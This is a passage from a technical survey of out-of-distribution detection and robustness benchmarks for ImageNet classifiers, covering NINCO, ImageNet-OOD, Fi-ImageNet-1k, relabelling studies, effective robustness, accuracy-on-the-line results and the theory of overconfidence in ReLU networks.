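Bitterwolf and colleagues built a replacement called NINCO, for "No ImageNet Class Objects". It has 5,879 images in 64 classes. Most are animals, plants and other organisms from the Species dataset, and the rest are foods, household objects and scenes. They examined every image themselves instead of hiring online workers. They displayed a vision transformer's top five predictions beside each image as a reminder of which of the 1,000 ImageNet classes to look for. They removed every image in which an object from those classes was even partly visible, along with every doubtful case.

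They also read the class names broadly. One of the keywords for ImageNet's orangutan class is the scientific name of the Bornean species, but "orangutan" is another, so they would not count a Sumatran orangutan as new.

The next table gives the FPR@95 on NINCO, averaged over the 64 classes. "Pretrained" means the network was trained on ImageNet-21K before it learned the 1,000 classes.

| Network | MSP | Energy | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | ViM |
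|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 51.9% | 36.9% | 27.5% | 31.2% | 32.6% |
| ConvNeXt, pretrained | 47.2% | 43.3% | 49.6% | 42.4% | 41.5% |
| ConvNeXt, not pretrained | 64.7% | 89.1% | 65.8% | 60.6% | 65.4% |
| ResNet-50, not pretrained | 72.4% | 77.9% | 85.9% | 69.5% | 78.6% |

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) failed to flag about half of the unknown objects, even on the best networks. Later detectors did far better on the pretrained transformer. But on networks without pretraining, only the relative Mahalanobis distance and scores based on the angle between feature vectors beat the MSP fairly consistently.

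The averages hide large differences between classes. On the pretrained transformer, the MSP accepted 7% of the gramophones, 97% of the Windsor chairs and all of the Galápagos fur seals. The Mahalanobis detector accepted only 16% of the chairs but 98% of the seals, which the network often took for sea lions. It also accepted 84% of the doughnuts, which the network confused with bagels.

### Synthetic unit tests

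NINCO comes with 17 "unit tests", each a set of 400 artificial images that any detector ought to reject. Some are plain black, white or grey. Others contain coloured stripes, several kinds of noise, or photographs with their pixels shuffled. Bitterwolf and colleagues suggest counting a test as failed if the detector accepts more than 10% of its images, and reporting the number of failures separately because an average would hide them.

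The MSP passed all 17 tests on the pretrained transformer and failed one on the pretrained ConvNeXt, where it accepted 13.5% of the images with horizontal stripes. On the same ConvNeXt, the Mahalanobis distance and ViM accepted every black, white and grey image. Such images occur in practice when a camera breaks or something covers the lens. The Mahalanobis distance, its relative version and ViM each failed several tests on at least 21 of the 26 networks.

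But on BiT, a large pretrained residual network, the MSP failed 11 of the 17 tests and accepted 93% of the blurred images with shuffled pixels, while the Mahalanobis distance and ViM passed every test. A detector's result on photographs of unknown objects is therefore weak evidence of how it will handle a blank image.

### ImageNet-OOD and changes of style

A hand-checked set can still differ from ImageNet in ways unrelated to class. Most of NINCO's images come from other collections, with their own cameras, framing and subjects. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky (2023) argued that detectors might rely on such differences. To prevent this, they built a set of 31,807 images in 637 classes, all from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected by the same process as those in ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

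ImageNet-OOD excludes every category above or below an ImageNet class in WordNet, such as "frozen dessert", which includes ice cream, to avoid the contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues had found in ImageNet-21K. It also excludes all living things, because WordNet mixes biological groups with everyday ones like "herbivore". Choosing classes that a person could tell apart from the ImageNet classes then took 20 hours and ruled out violas, which look too much like violins. Removing mislabelled images took another six hours.

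Yang and colleagues compared ImageNet-OOD with ImageNet-R, which shows known classes as drawings, toys and other renditions. They used a separate network to group the images in both sets by distance from ImageNet. At equal distances, the newer detectors flagged familiar objects in an unusual style more readily than new objects in ordinary photographs. Yang and colleagues also zoomed in on a picture of an ostrich. The classifier's answer stayed the same, but the picture's rank among the ImageNet-OOD scores fell by 38% with ViM and 40% with ReAct. The detectors also responded strongly to changes of style when run on networks with random weights, which cannot have learned any classes.

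Across nine detectors and 13 networks, the newer methods were barely better than the MSP at detecting new classes on ImageNet-OOD. Yang and colleagues argue that the newer methods did better on earlier benchmarks because they no longer flag familiar images that the classifier gets wrong. The MSP tends to be low on those images, which helps it catch errors but makes it worse at finding new classes.

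The large gains on NINCO with a pretrained transformer seem to contradict this. Hidden differences in style may explain part of those gains, but the network also matters, because most detectors gained little or nothing on NINCO without pretraining. ImageNet-OOD also leaves out animals and plants, so it cannot be used to test whether detectors can distinguish a new species from a familiar one.

### Errors in ImageNet's own labels

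OOD tests also assume that each ImageNet validation image shows one of the 1,000 classes. The organisers' check found very few errors, but later estimates of the error rate in the validation labels are much higher. Rozumnyi and colleagues cite an estimate of about 6%, and *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) gives one of about 20%.

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) points out that workers in the original vote judged one proposed label per picture and did not have to choose among similar classes. A worker who had never heard of a sidewinder could therefore easily approve a picture of one as a horned viper.

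Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. A third of the images showed more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% showed none.

In ImageNet-C, a single wrong label carries over to all 75 distorted copies of an image. The effect on an ordinary classifier's score is probably modest. With the new labels, accuracy on clean images rose by at most 1.2 points for classifiers trained on ImageNet, and by five to six points for general-purpose models that accept both images and text. Part of the rise comes from the new scheme accepting any correct label when an image has several. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues had already relabelled the validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), and found that recent classifiers' gains were substantially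 smaller on their labels than on the original ones. Some of the apparent progress therefore came from learning the quirks of ImageNet's labelling.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

Rozumnyi and colleagues, from the same research group as Volkov and colleagues, built an OOD test from the labelling mistakes. Images that the original workers had approved by mistake come from the same source as the familiar ones and look similar to them. They started with 2,597 validation images that had received no class in the relabelling. The annotators had marked 474 of these as "no ImageNet-1k class" and 2,123 as "uncertain".

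For each image, the checkers had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that an image–text model ranked closest, and a list of classes that people often confuse with the original one. They worked in three stages:

1. Two people independently judged whether the image was OOD, contained a known class or was ambiguous. To call it OOD, they had to name the object and find no known class anywhere in the picture.
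2. If they agreed, their verdict was final.
3. If they disagreed, a third person joined them to review the image. Unless all three agreed, they marked it ambiguous.

This process confirmed 655 images as OOD, covering 522 different things. Another 962 turned out to contain a known class, and 980 remained ambiguous. Just over half of the 655 show something closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel or a concert tuba labelled as a French horn. Others are much less related, such as a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

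Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 detectors each, and eight image–text models. The table shows results for EVA-02 and for SigLIP 2, an image–text model. The NegLabel rows compare each picture with a list of extra words as well as the class names:

| Model and score | FPR@95 |
|---|---|
| EVA-02, MSP | 70.5% |
| EVA-02, Mahalanobis++ (its best detector) | 65.0% |
| SigLIP 2, best score using only the class names | 71.8% |
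| SigLIP 2, NegLabel with 5,000 WordNet words | 68.9% |
| SigLIP 2, NegLabel with 20 lookalikes per class from GPT-5.4 | 51.3% |
| SigLIP 2, NegLabel with both lists | 51.2% |
| SigLIP 2, NegLabel with the true names of the test objects | 6.0% |

No usable combination had an FPR@95 below 51%. EVA-02's best FPR@95 was 65.0% on this test set, compared with 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. On a ResNet-50, the MSP accepted 85.8% of the unknown objects and the best detector accepted 80.2%. Near relatives only partly explain the high rates, since the image–text models' version of the MSP accepted, on average, 83.1% of them and 75.6% of the other unknown objects.

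The method in the last row of the table couldn't be deployed because it uses the answers, but it shows that SigLIP 2 can usually distinguish the unknown objects from the known classes. If the model's list contains "weasel" but not "tayra", "weasel" may be the best match for a picture of a tayra, so the picture looks familiar. With both words on the list, the model can usually pick the right one. The main difficulty is therefore knowing which alternatives to offer, and simply adding more words does not solve it. When Rozumnyi and colleagues used about 74 lookalikes per class instead of 20, the average FPR@95 over the eight image–text models rose slightly, from about 59% to 61%.

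NINCO provides similar tentative evidence about ordinary classifiers. The Mahalanobis detector nearly always accepted its images of Galápagos fur seals, but a transformer that had learned all the ImageNet-21K classes, which include fur seals, correctly identified 92% of them.

The 6.0% may be somewhat too favorable, because an image entered the set only if people could name the object, often with help from GPT-5.4's description or a search engine. Images of objects that no model can name are probably among the 980 ambiguous ones that the researchers left out.

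### Sample size, judgement and selection

Bitterwolf and colleagues estimated contamination rates from samples of 400 images, so the 59.5% for Places could be off by about five points in either direction. An error of that size would not change the main finding. The cleaned samples are a weaker basis for comparing detectors, since only 153 images from Places and 151 from the easy half of SSB remained. Fi-ImageNet-1k is also small, but its margin of error is below four points, far less than its gap from NINCO. It is too small to show which detector is best, because the top two are within three points of each other on all eight classifiers.

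Disagreement over what counts as a known class is harder to deal with. The second check found a known class in 197 of the 474 images that the relabelling team had said contained no ImageNet class. Volkov and colleagues' 3.8% is therefore probably too high, and the 655 confirmed images make up only 1.3% of the validation set. Their annotators were not wildlife experts. In an earlier study, when GPT-4o disagreed with them on difficult images, they accepted its answer wholly or partly about half the time.

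The researchers also disagree about how thoroughly to search each image. Bitterwolf and colleagues rejected an image if any known object was partly visible. Volkov and colleagues first tried to label every visible object but stopped because the result depended on how long each annotator searched for things a few dozen pixels wide. They now label only what stands out at first sight. A street scene with a tiny car wheel in the distance is contaminated under Bitterwolf and colleagues' rule but may not be under Volkov and colleagues'.

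The strict rule probably overstates how much contamination affects a detector. If the cleaned result for Places holds for the whole set, EVA-02 accepted only about a third of the Places images that contain a known class. Most of those objects were evidently too small or marginal for EVA-02 to accept the image.

None of these sets is a random sample of what a system will meet. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes to be varied and difficult, and say that nobody can sample at random from everything that might turn up. Fi-ImageNet-1k contains only images that had already misled the people who checked ImageNet's labels. Suppose one in ten of the unknown objects a system meets is as hard to reject as those images, and the rest are as easy as the iNaturalist plants. If the system matched EVA-02's best result on each set, it would accept about 8% of the unknown objects, or about 33% if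 half were as hard as the Fi-ImageNet-1k images.

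## Comparisons across many models

Developers use ImageNet-C and the OOD test sets hoping that a classifier that does well on them will also handle changes nobody thought to test. Researchers have checked this by running many trained models on many test sets and seeing whether the scores correlate.

### A second ImageNet test set

The mildest shift to test is a new set of images collected in the same way as the old ones. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built such a set, ImageNetV2, by repeating the steps that had produced ImageNet's validation images. They took images uploaded to Flickr in a similar period and gave Mechanical Turk workers almost the same task and instructions. ImageNetV2 has 10,000 images, ten for each class.

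Every model did worse on the new images, typically by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. But the order of the models hardly changed (AlexNet came 64th on both sets), and a straight line describes the results well:

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{new}} = 1.11\,\mathrm{acc}_{\mathrm{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

The slope means that each point gained on the original validation set came with a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. Researchers had been tuning models on the same 50,000 validation images for almost ten years, and gains that came from fitting those particular images would have shrunk on new ones. Recht and colleagues cannot rule out a penalty that affected every model equally. ImageNetV2 is also a weak test of overfitting to ImageNet's labelling. Its labels come from a copy of the original procedure, so a model that had learned the quirks of that labelling,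 as Beyer and colleagues' relabelling suggests some did, would keep its advantage.

The size of the drop is less solid than the ranking. Recht and colleagues recorded each image's selection frequency, the share of workers who agreed that it showed the class, and made three versions of the test set:

| Version of ImageNetV2 | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
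| Frequencies matched to the original images | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Only images with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most selected images per class | 93% | +2.1 points |

All three test sets contain correctly labelled pictures from the same source, yet average accuracy differs by about 14 points between them. This is as large as the gap between the best and worst convolutional networks tested, excluding AlexNet and a few small networks of similar accuracy. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, later found that the matching procedure had introduced a bias. After they remeasured the selection frequencies and corrected for the bias, only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

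### Effective robustness

Because accuracy on the old images predicts accuracy on the new ones, a more accurate model looks more robust even if it copes with the shift no better than expected. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore compare each model f with what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They call the difference effective robustness:

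$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one. The function β gives the typical acc₂ of standard models with the same acc₁. Taori and colleagues fit it to models trained only on ImageNet with no special robustness measures. Relative mCE, by contrast, treats every standard model as if it should lose the same number of points.

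A method can raise effective robustness and still be useless, so they add a second measure, relative robustness. For a model f′ made by applying the method to f, it is

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

Suppose β is the ImageNetV2 line and a standard classifier lies exactly on it, with 80% accuracy on the ordinary images and 68.6% on the new ones. A new training method changes these to 70% and 60%. The line predicts 57.5% on the new images for a model with 70% ordinary accuracy, so effective robustness is +2.5 points. Relative robustness is −8.6 points, so the old classifier is the better choice for accuracy on the new images.

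Adversarial training shows a similar pattern. On a test that scores models on their worst frame in a short stretch of video, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But ResNet-50s trained this way were on average 8.5 points less accurate on that test than the ordinary ResNet-50.

### From synthetic corruptions to natural shifts

Taori and colleagues ran 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. Some conditions were synthetic, including the ImageNet-C corruptions and adversarial attacks. Others were natural, meaning that they used photographs or video frames that nobody had altered. Among the models with a robustness measure or extra training data, they then asked whether robustness to corruptions went with effective robustness on natural shifts:

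| Natural shift | Correlation with corruption robustness |
|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.24 |
| ObjectNet (objects in varied scenes and unusual views) | −0.01 |
| ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) | 0.35 |
| Frames from YouTube videos | 0.52 |
| Frames from ImageNet's video collection | 0.61 |

A correlation of 0.24 means corruption robustness accounts for about 6% of the variation in effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation is stronger for video frames, but Taori and colleagues do not settle on a reason.

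Individual corruptions did not work as substitutes for natural distribution shifts either. Accuracy on brightened images had one of the highest correlations with ImageNetV2, at 0.56, but a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images had an effective robustness of −0.3 points on ImageNetV2. A model trained on images with altered colour saturation lost only 1 point of accuracy when the saturation changed, compared with 12 for an ordinary model, but it lost 18 points on the video test, where the ordinary model lost 19.

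Training on more varied data was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, but it helped very little on ImageNetV2. The largest gain among the more accurate models was 2.1 points, for a network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes. A network trained on 300 million images from Google had an effective robustness of −0.2.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* reached a more favourable verdict on synthetic benchmarks. Its evidence includes the photographs of real blur and the renditions in ImageNet-R, and also pictures of shopfronts from Google StreetView. The shopfront classifiers trained on pictures taken in the United States, Mexico and Canada in 2019. All figures in the table are error rates except the first row:

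| Test | Ordinary ResNet-50 | With AugMix | With DeepAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C (mCE) | 76.7% | 65.3% | 60.4% |
| Real blurry photographs | 58.7% | 54.4% | 54.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 63.9% | 58.9% | 57.8% |
| Shopfronts, same countries, year and camera | 27.2% | 26.6% | 30.5% |
| Shopfronts in France | 56.7% | 55.4% | 59.1% |

Using both methods together lowered the error further, to 51.7% on the blurry photographs and 53.2% on ImageNet-R. The move to France doubled the error, and neither method did much to reduce that increase. A fourth dataset contained images of clothing that varied in the size of the garment, the viewpoint, the zoom and how much of the garment was hidden. These changes cut the ordinary model's average score from 77.6 to 55.1, and no method tested raised it by more than about three points.

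The two sets of results are compatible. AugMix and DeepAugment disturb texture and fine detail in the training pictures, the same features that blur and painting disturb. Relying less on texture gives a network no particular advantage on ImageNetV2, which contains ordinary photographs, or on pictures of French shops, which differ in architecture. Taori and colleagues found this pattern within a single network when they added DeepAugment and ImageNet-R to their own collection. A ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and DeepAugment had an effective robustness of 14.2 points on ImageNet-C, 10.2 on ImageNet-R and −0.1 on ImageNetV2. Among models made robust by means other than adversarial training, corruption robustness correlated with robustness on ImageNet-R at 0.76.

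The remaining disagreement is partly due to the studies addressing different questions. Taori and colleagues tested whether average robustness across many corruptions predicts robustness to natural shifts in general, and found that it does not. *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested whether gains on synthetic corruptions ever carry over to natural shifts, and found that they do when the natural shift damages the same features. Developers therefore have good reason to look at ImageNet-C if they expect blurry pictures, but very little if they are moving a product to another country.

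### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) tested how widely the straight-line pattern holds. They trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to transformers, and plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary data against its accuracy on shifted data. The fit was close for ImageNetV2 (R² of 0.996, where 1 is a perfect fit), a remake of the CIFAR-10 test set (0.997), simulated fog on CIFAR-10 (0.990) and satellite photographs from later years (0.984). Making a model larger, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the same line.

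The lines are straightest after a probit transformation, which replaces each accuracy with Φ⁻¹ of that accuracy, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Recht and colleagues had offered a simple model of why. Give every image a difficulty τ and every classifier a skill s, and suppose the classifier is right with probability Φ(s − τ). If the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the classifier's accuracy is

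$$\mathrm{acc} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

On the probit scale, accuracy on any such test set is therefore a linear function of skill, so accuracies on two such test sets are linear functions of each other. Suppose the old images have a mean difficulty of 0 and the new ones 0.5, both with a variance of 1. A classifier with a skill of 1 drops from 76% to 64%, and one with a skill of 2 drops from 92% to 86%. The stronger classifier would look more robust if we counted lost points, because it loses half as many, but the increase in difficulty is the same for both.

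The model assumes that all classifiers find the same images hard. Several of the exceptions look like cases where they do not:

- **Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10.** The R² was only 0.44. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same covariance as the photographs, so that neighbouring pixels varied together as they do in real pictures, it rose to 0.93. This agrees with their theory, in which a line appears if the shift leaves the covariance of the data unchanged apart from its scale.
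- **Tissue slides from a new hospital.** Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the hospitals they had trained on scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one.
- **Training on other data.** Pretraining sometimes lifts models off the line, because the extra data can contain information about the shift. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) describes CLIP as far above the line for ImageNet models, and notes that changing only the size of a training set has no such effect.
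- **Noisy labels.** *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that when some training labels are wrong and the inputs contain irrelevant features, more training data can lower the error on ordinary inputs while raising it on shifted ones. The line then slopes the wrong way.

### Detection, accuracy and general capability

OOD detection also tends to improve with ordinary accuracy. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, trained classifiers on some of the classes in small image datasets and used the remaining classes as unknowns. They compared the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with two versions of a more elaborate method. Across methods and datasets, accuracy on the known classes correlated with AUROC for detecting the unknown ones at 0.95.

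For ImageNet, the unknown classes came from the larger ImageNet-21K database and were divided into a hard set, whose classes resemble the known ones, and an easy set. Across several types of network, the correlation was 0.88 for the hard set and 0.63 for the easy set. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both. A vision transformer did not follow the trend, but it had been pretrained on some of the "unknown" classes.

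These two sets make up the Semantic Shift Benchmark. Bitterwolf and colleagues later found known objects in them, and these objects may have weakened the correlations by penalising better classifiers.

Vaze and colleagues used the link to improve the baseline by training the classifier for longer, with more varied augmentation and label smoothing, and replacing the MSP with the maximum logit. The improved baseline matched or beat specialised methods on most of the standard tests and had the best published results on four of six. When they gave a leading specialised method the same training, its remaining advantage was negligible. Part of the reported progress in detection therefore came from better classifiers.

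In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether safety benchmarks in general measure anything beyond capability. For chat models, they collect scores on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and use the first principal component, the weighted combination of scores that varies most across models, as each model's capability score. They then calculate the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, and Ren and colleagues treat anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two common measures of alignment with human preferences, correlate with the capability score at 78.7% and 62.1%.

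For image classifiers, Ren and colleagues use ImageNet accuracy as the capability score. By that standard, both of the tests in question here mostly track capability when researchers compare ordinary networks. Vaze and colleagues' correlations are all above 0.6. Ranking the nine networks in Hendrycks and Dietterich's 2019 results gives a correlation of 0.96 between clean accuracy and a good mCE, and 0.73 even with relative mCE. (Nine networks are few, and Vaze and colleagues did not use rank correlations, so the comparison with the 40% threshold is rough.)

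A method can improve one score alone even when the two scores are highly correlated. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE by 23 points while its clean error rose by 0.3. The mCE is thus more useful for judging a change to one network than for comparing an old network with a newer, more accurate one. Ren and colleagues recommend reporting how new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and add that a low correlation does not make a benchmark good.

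### Predicting accuracy without labels

People running a deployed system usually have many new inputs but no correct labels for them. There are several methods for estimating accuracy from the unlabelled inputs alone, and one of them, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), uses scores like the MSP directly. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of ordinary test images, and 80% of those images have an MSP above 0.7. If only 55% of the new images score above 0.7, ATC predicts an accuracy of 55%. Another method, Agreement, measures how often separately trained models give the same answer, which tends to fall along with accuracy.

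Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, compared ten such methods on 29 shifted test sets with 1,444 trained models. For each test set, they measured the rank correlation between the predicted scores and the models' true accuracies, and counted a method as effective if it exceeded 0.7:

| Test set | What changes | ATC | Agreement | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Corruption | 0.95 | 0.99 | 9 |
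| ImageNet-C | Corruption, highest severity only | 0.93 | 0.93 | 4 |
| NICO++ | Background | 0.97 | 0.93 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | New photographs | 0.99 | 1.00 | 5 |
| ImageNet-R | Artistic style | 0.74 | 0.93 | 4 |
| iWildCam | Camera location | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | Hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | 2 |
| CelebA | Only blond men | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0 |
| CheXpert | Only women who are ill | 0.05 | −0.53 | 1 |

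Yu and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on synthetic corruptions and generally fail on natural shifts, but there were exceptions to both findings, since most methods fell short on ImageNet-C and nearly all succeeded with new backgrounds. No method worked in every test. Trying ATC only on corrupted images would not have shown a developer how badly it does on chest X-rays.

The worst results came from groups that break a pattern in the training data. In CelebA, a set of faces labelled by hair colour, most of the blond people are women. Classifiers learn to use sex as a clue and label blond men as not blond with high confidence. Any method that infers accuracy from confidence will therefore overestimate such a classifier's accuracy on blond men. The methods worked about as well as usual when Yu and colleagues split another dataset by object class, which involves no such misleading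 clue.

### Applying the results to one system

A correlation across models leaves a good deal uncertain about any one of them. At a correlation of 0.88, the figure for the hard ImageNet set, the scatter around the fitted line is still 47% as large as the scatter among all the models, and at 0.63 it is 78% as large. The correlation is also higher when the pool of models varies widely in accuracy, for example from AlexNet to a recent transformer, because any score related to accuracy will follow those differences. A developer normally chooses among a few models that are about equally accurate, where departures from the line matter more than the overall trend. The tissue classifiers are the extreme case, scoring 95% on in-distribution data and between 50% and 95% on out-of-distribution data.

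Rankings also don't show how accurate the models are. A method in ODP-Bench could get a perfect rank correlation while overestimating every model's accuracy by 20 points. Its estimates would be good enough for choosing a model, but not for deciding whether that model is accurate enough to deploy.

Effective robustness does concern levels, but calculating it requires β, and fitting β takes labelled examples from the shift in question. A hospital with enough labelled slides from its own scanner to fit β could test its classifier on them directly.

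## What theory says a classifier can detect

As Pearce and colleagues pointed out, no score computed from a classifier's features can separate familiar from unfamiliar images that have the same features. Much of the theory of OOD detection concerns how often familiar and unfamiliar images share features, and whether any other method could do better.

### Features a classifier has no reason to learn

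Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that using a classifier to detect OOD inputs is a mistake in principle. A network trained to tell cats from dogs learns features that separate the two. Training doesn't require it to learn what distinguishes both from an aeroplane, so it may confidently classify an aeroplane as a dog if the picture contains a feature it uses to recognise dogs. The MSP measures uncertainty between the known classes and the Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the features are, but neither is the probability that the input came from a different distribution.

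*Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) illustrates the problem with a linear classifier. Suppose a classifier receives two measurements, ear shape and amount of metal. Cats and dogs contain no metal, so training with a penalty on large weights leaves the weight on metal at zero. An object with dog-like "ears" and a hundred units of metal then gets exactly the same logits as a dog. In general, if A is the classifier's weight matrix and δ is the difference between a familiar input and an unfamiliar one, the logits change by

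$$A(x+\delta) - Ax = A\delta$$

This is zero whenever δ lies entirely in directions that the classifier ignores.

Li and colleagues produced the same failure in real networks. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled many dogs as trucks, about as confidently as it labelled real trucks. In another network, trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, the features for dogs almost coincided with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

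Networks with two or three classes are extreme cases because they need few features. An ImageNet classifier has to separate 1,000 classes and should learn many more features. Li and colleagues therefore also tested ImageNet classifiers and found errors in both directions.

Classifiers have low confidence on some familiar images for a good reason. A picture of a desk may show a keyboard, a mouse and a monitor, all ImageNet classes, so the classifier divides its probability among them. Li and colleagues used Beyer and colleagues' relabelling to find such images and compared them with ImageNet-OOD, whose new classes come from the same source as ImageNet. Confidence-based scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60%.

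Classifiers assign high confidence to many unfamiliar images. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, the MSP had an average FPR@95 of 66.5%, and the other confidence-based scores also averaged above 60%. The table shows three of the networks. DINOv2 was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images before learning the ImageNet classes.

| Network | ImageNet-OOD, MSP | ImageNet-OOD, maximum logit | Textures, MSP | Textures, maximum logit |
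|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 84.6% | 71.0% | 57.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 80.4% | 66.2% | 54.4% |
| DINOv2, largest version | 56.2% | 44.8% | 48.0% | 34.4% |

Known objects in the test images cannot explain all of this, because the rates are higher on ImageNet-OOD than on Textures, and ImageNet-OOD was built to exclude such objects.

Li and colleagues trained an "oracle" to find out how much of the error a better score could remove. The oracle is a linear classifier that learns from the features of both familiar and OOD images, an advantage no real detector has. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, its AUROC for separating ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD was more than five points short of perfect. Li and colleagues call this shortfall irreducible, which is too strong. A linear classifier can miss differences that a more flexible one would find, and detectors such as KNN are not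 linear.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few dozen or few hundred directions that worked best for a given OOD set, and the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than ten points on average. Irrelevant features had obscured the useful information, which explains more of the failures. However, the 32 directions that helped most on ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and on iNaturalist's plants, so a developer who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect cannot tell which directions to keep. Combining features with logits, as ViM does, did not consistently beat using either alone.

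*MOOD* (2026) found even worse results outside image classification, in models that predict the properties of materials. Across 264 test settings, the best post-hoc detector had a mean AUROC of 53.1%. Supervised probes, which serve the same purpose as the oracle, averaged only 54.3%, so in most settings a better score could have improved detection only a little.

A low AUROC can also come from an error in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced failures on one near-OOD benchmark to a class that the model had trained on and the benchmark counted as OOD. Correcting this error raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

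Li and colleagues also reject the common proposal to detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring disagreement among several plausible classifiers, for example in an ensemble. Such disagreement reflects how loosely the training data constrain the classifier, so it should vanish with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. When they tested this with a single linear layer trained to classify aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument is weaker for ensembles of whole networks, because deep networks can agree on every familiar input and still disagree elsewhere.

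### Confidence far from the training data

One might expect a classifier to become less certain as inputs get stranger. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that for a large family of networks the opposite eventually happens. A ReLU network is built from units that compute a weighted sum and replace any negative result with zero. The proof takes an input x, multiplies it by a growing number α, and follows what happens to the logits:

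1. As long as no unit switches on or off, the whole network acts as one linear formula. The network therefore divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own formula.
2. As α grows, the input moves outwards in a straight line. It cannot re-enter a region it has left, so after finitely many crossings it stays in one region for good.
3. Inside that last region, the logit of class k is α(vₖ·x) + aₖ, where vₖ and aₖ are fixed. The class with the steepest slope pulls ahead, and its lead grows in proportion to α.
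4. Softmax depends only on the gaps between logits, so the probability of the leading class approaches one:

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{l\neq k}\exp\left(-\alpha\,(v_k-v_l)\cdot x-(a_k-a_l)\right)}$$

Suppose two classes have logits of 0.3α and 0.1α + 2. At α = 10 they tie and the confidence is 50%. At α = 20 the gap is 2 and the confidence is 88%, and at α = 40 the gap is 6 and the confidence is 99.8%. Temperature scaling only delays this rise in confidence, because it divides the slopes by a constant.

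The theorem holds for almost every direction, provided that no two classes have the same slopes v in the last region. Trained networks almost always meet this condition. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits depend on the distance to stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, the logits approach zero, so the class probabilities become nearly equal.

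Pixels have a minimum and a maximum value, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore measured how much they had to scale up random noise before a classifier became 99.9% confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10. After they clipped the pixels back to the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images.

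The theorem shows that confidence need not fall with distance, but it does not explain why a classifier mistakes a tayra for a weasel, since those pictures are close together. It also does not apply to every detector. If the gap between logits grows without limit, the features that produce them must grow too, and the Mahalanobis distance would increase with them.

Hein and colleagues' remedy is to train on noise. At each step, the method searches near a noise image for the version that gets the highest confidence, then trains the network to be less confident on that version. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this raised the AUROC on house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1% without increasing the test error. On CIFAR-100 images, which look much more like the training data, the AUROC fell slightly, from 85.6% to 85.2%. The network trained this way still reached 99.9% confidence when the noise was scaled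 up far enough. A later paper, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023), instead adds an extra class to the network, whose probability provably exceeds that of the original classes far from the data.

### When detection is learnable

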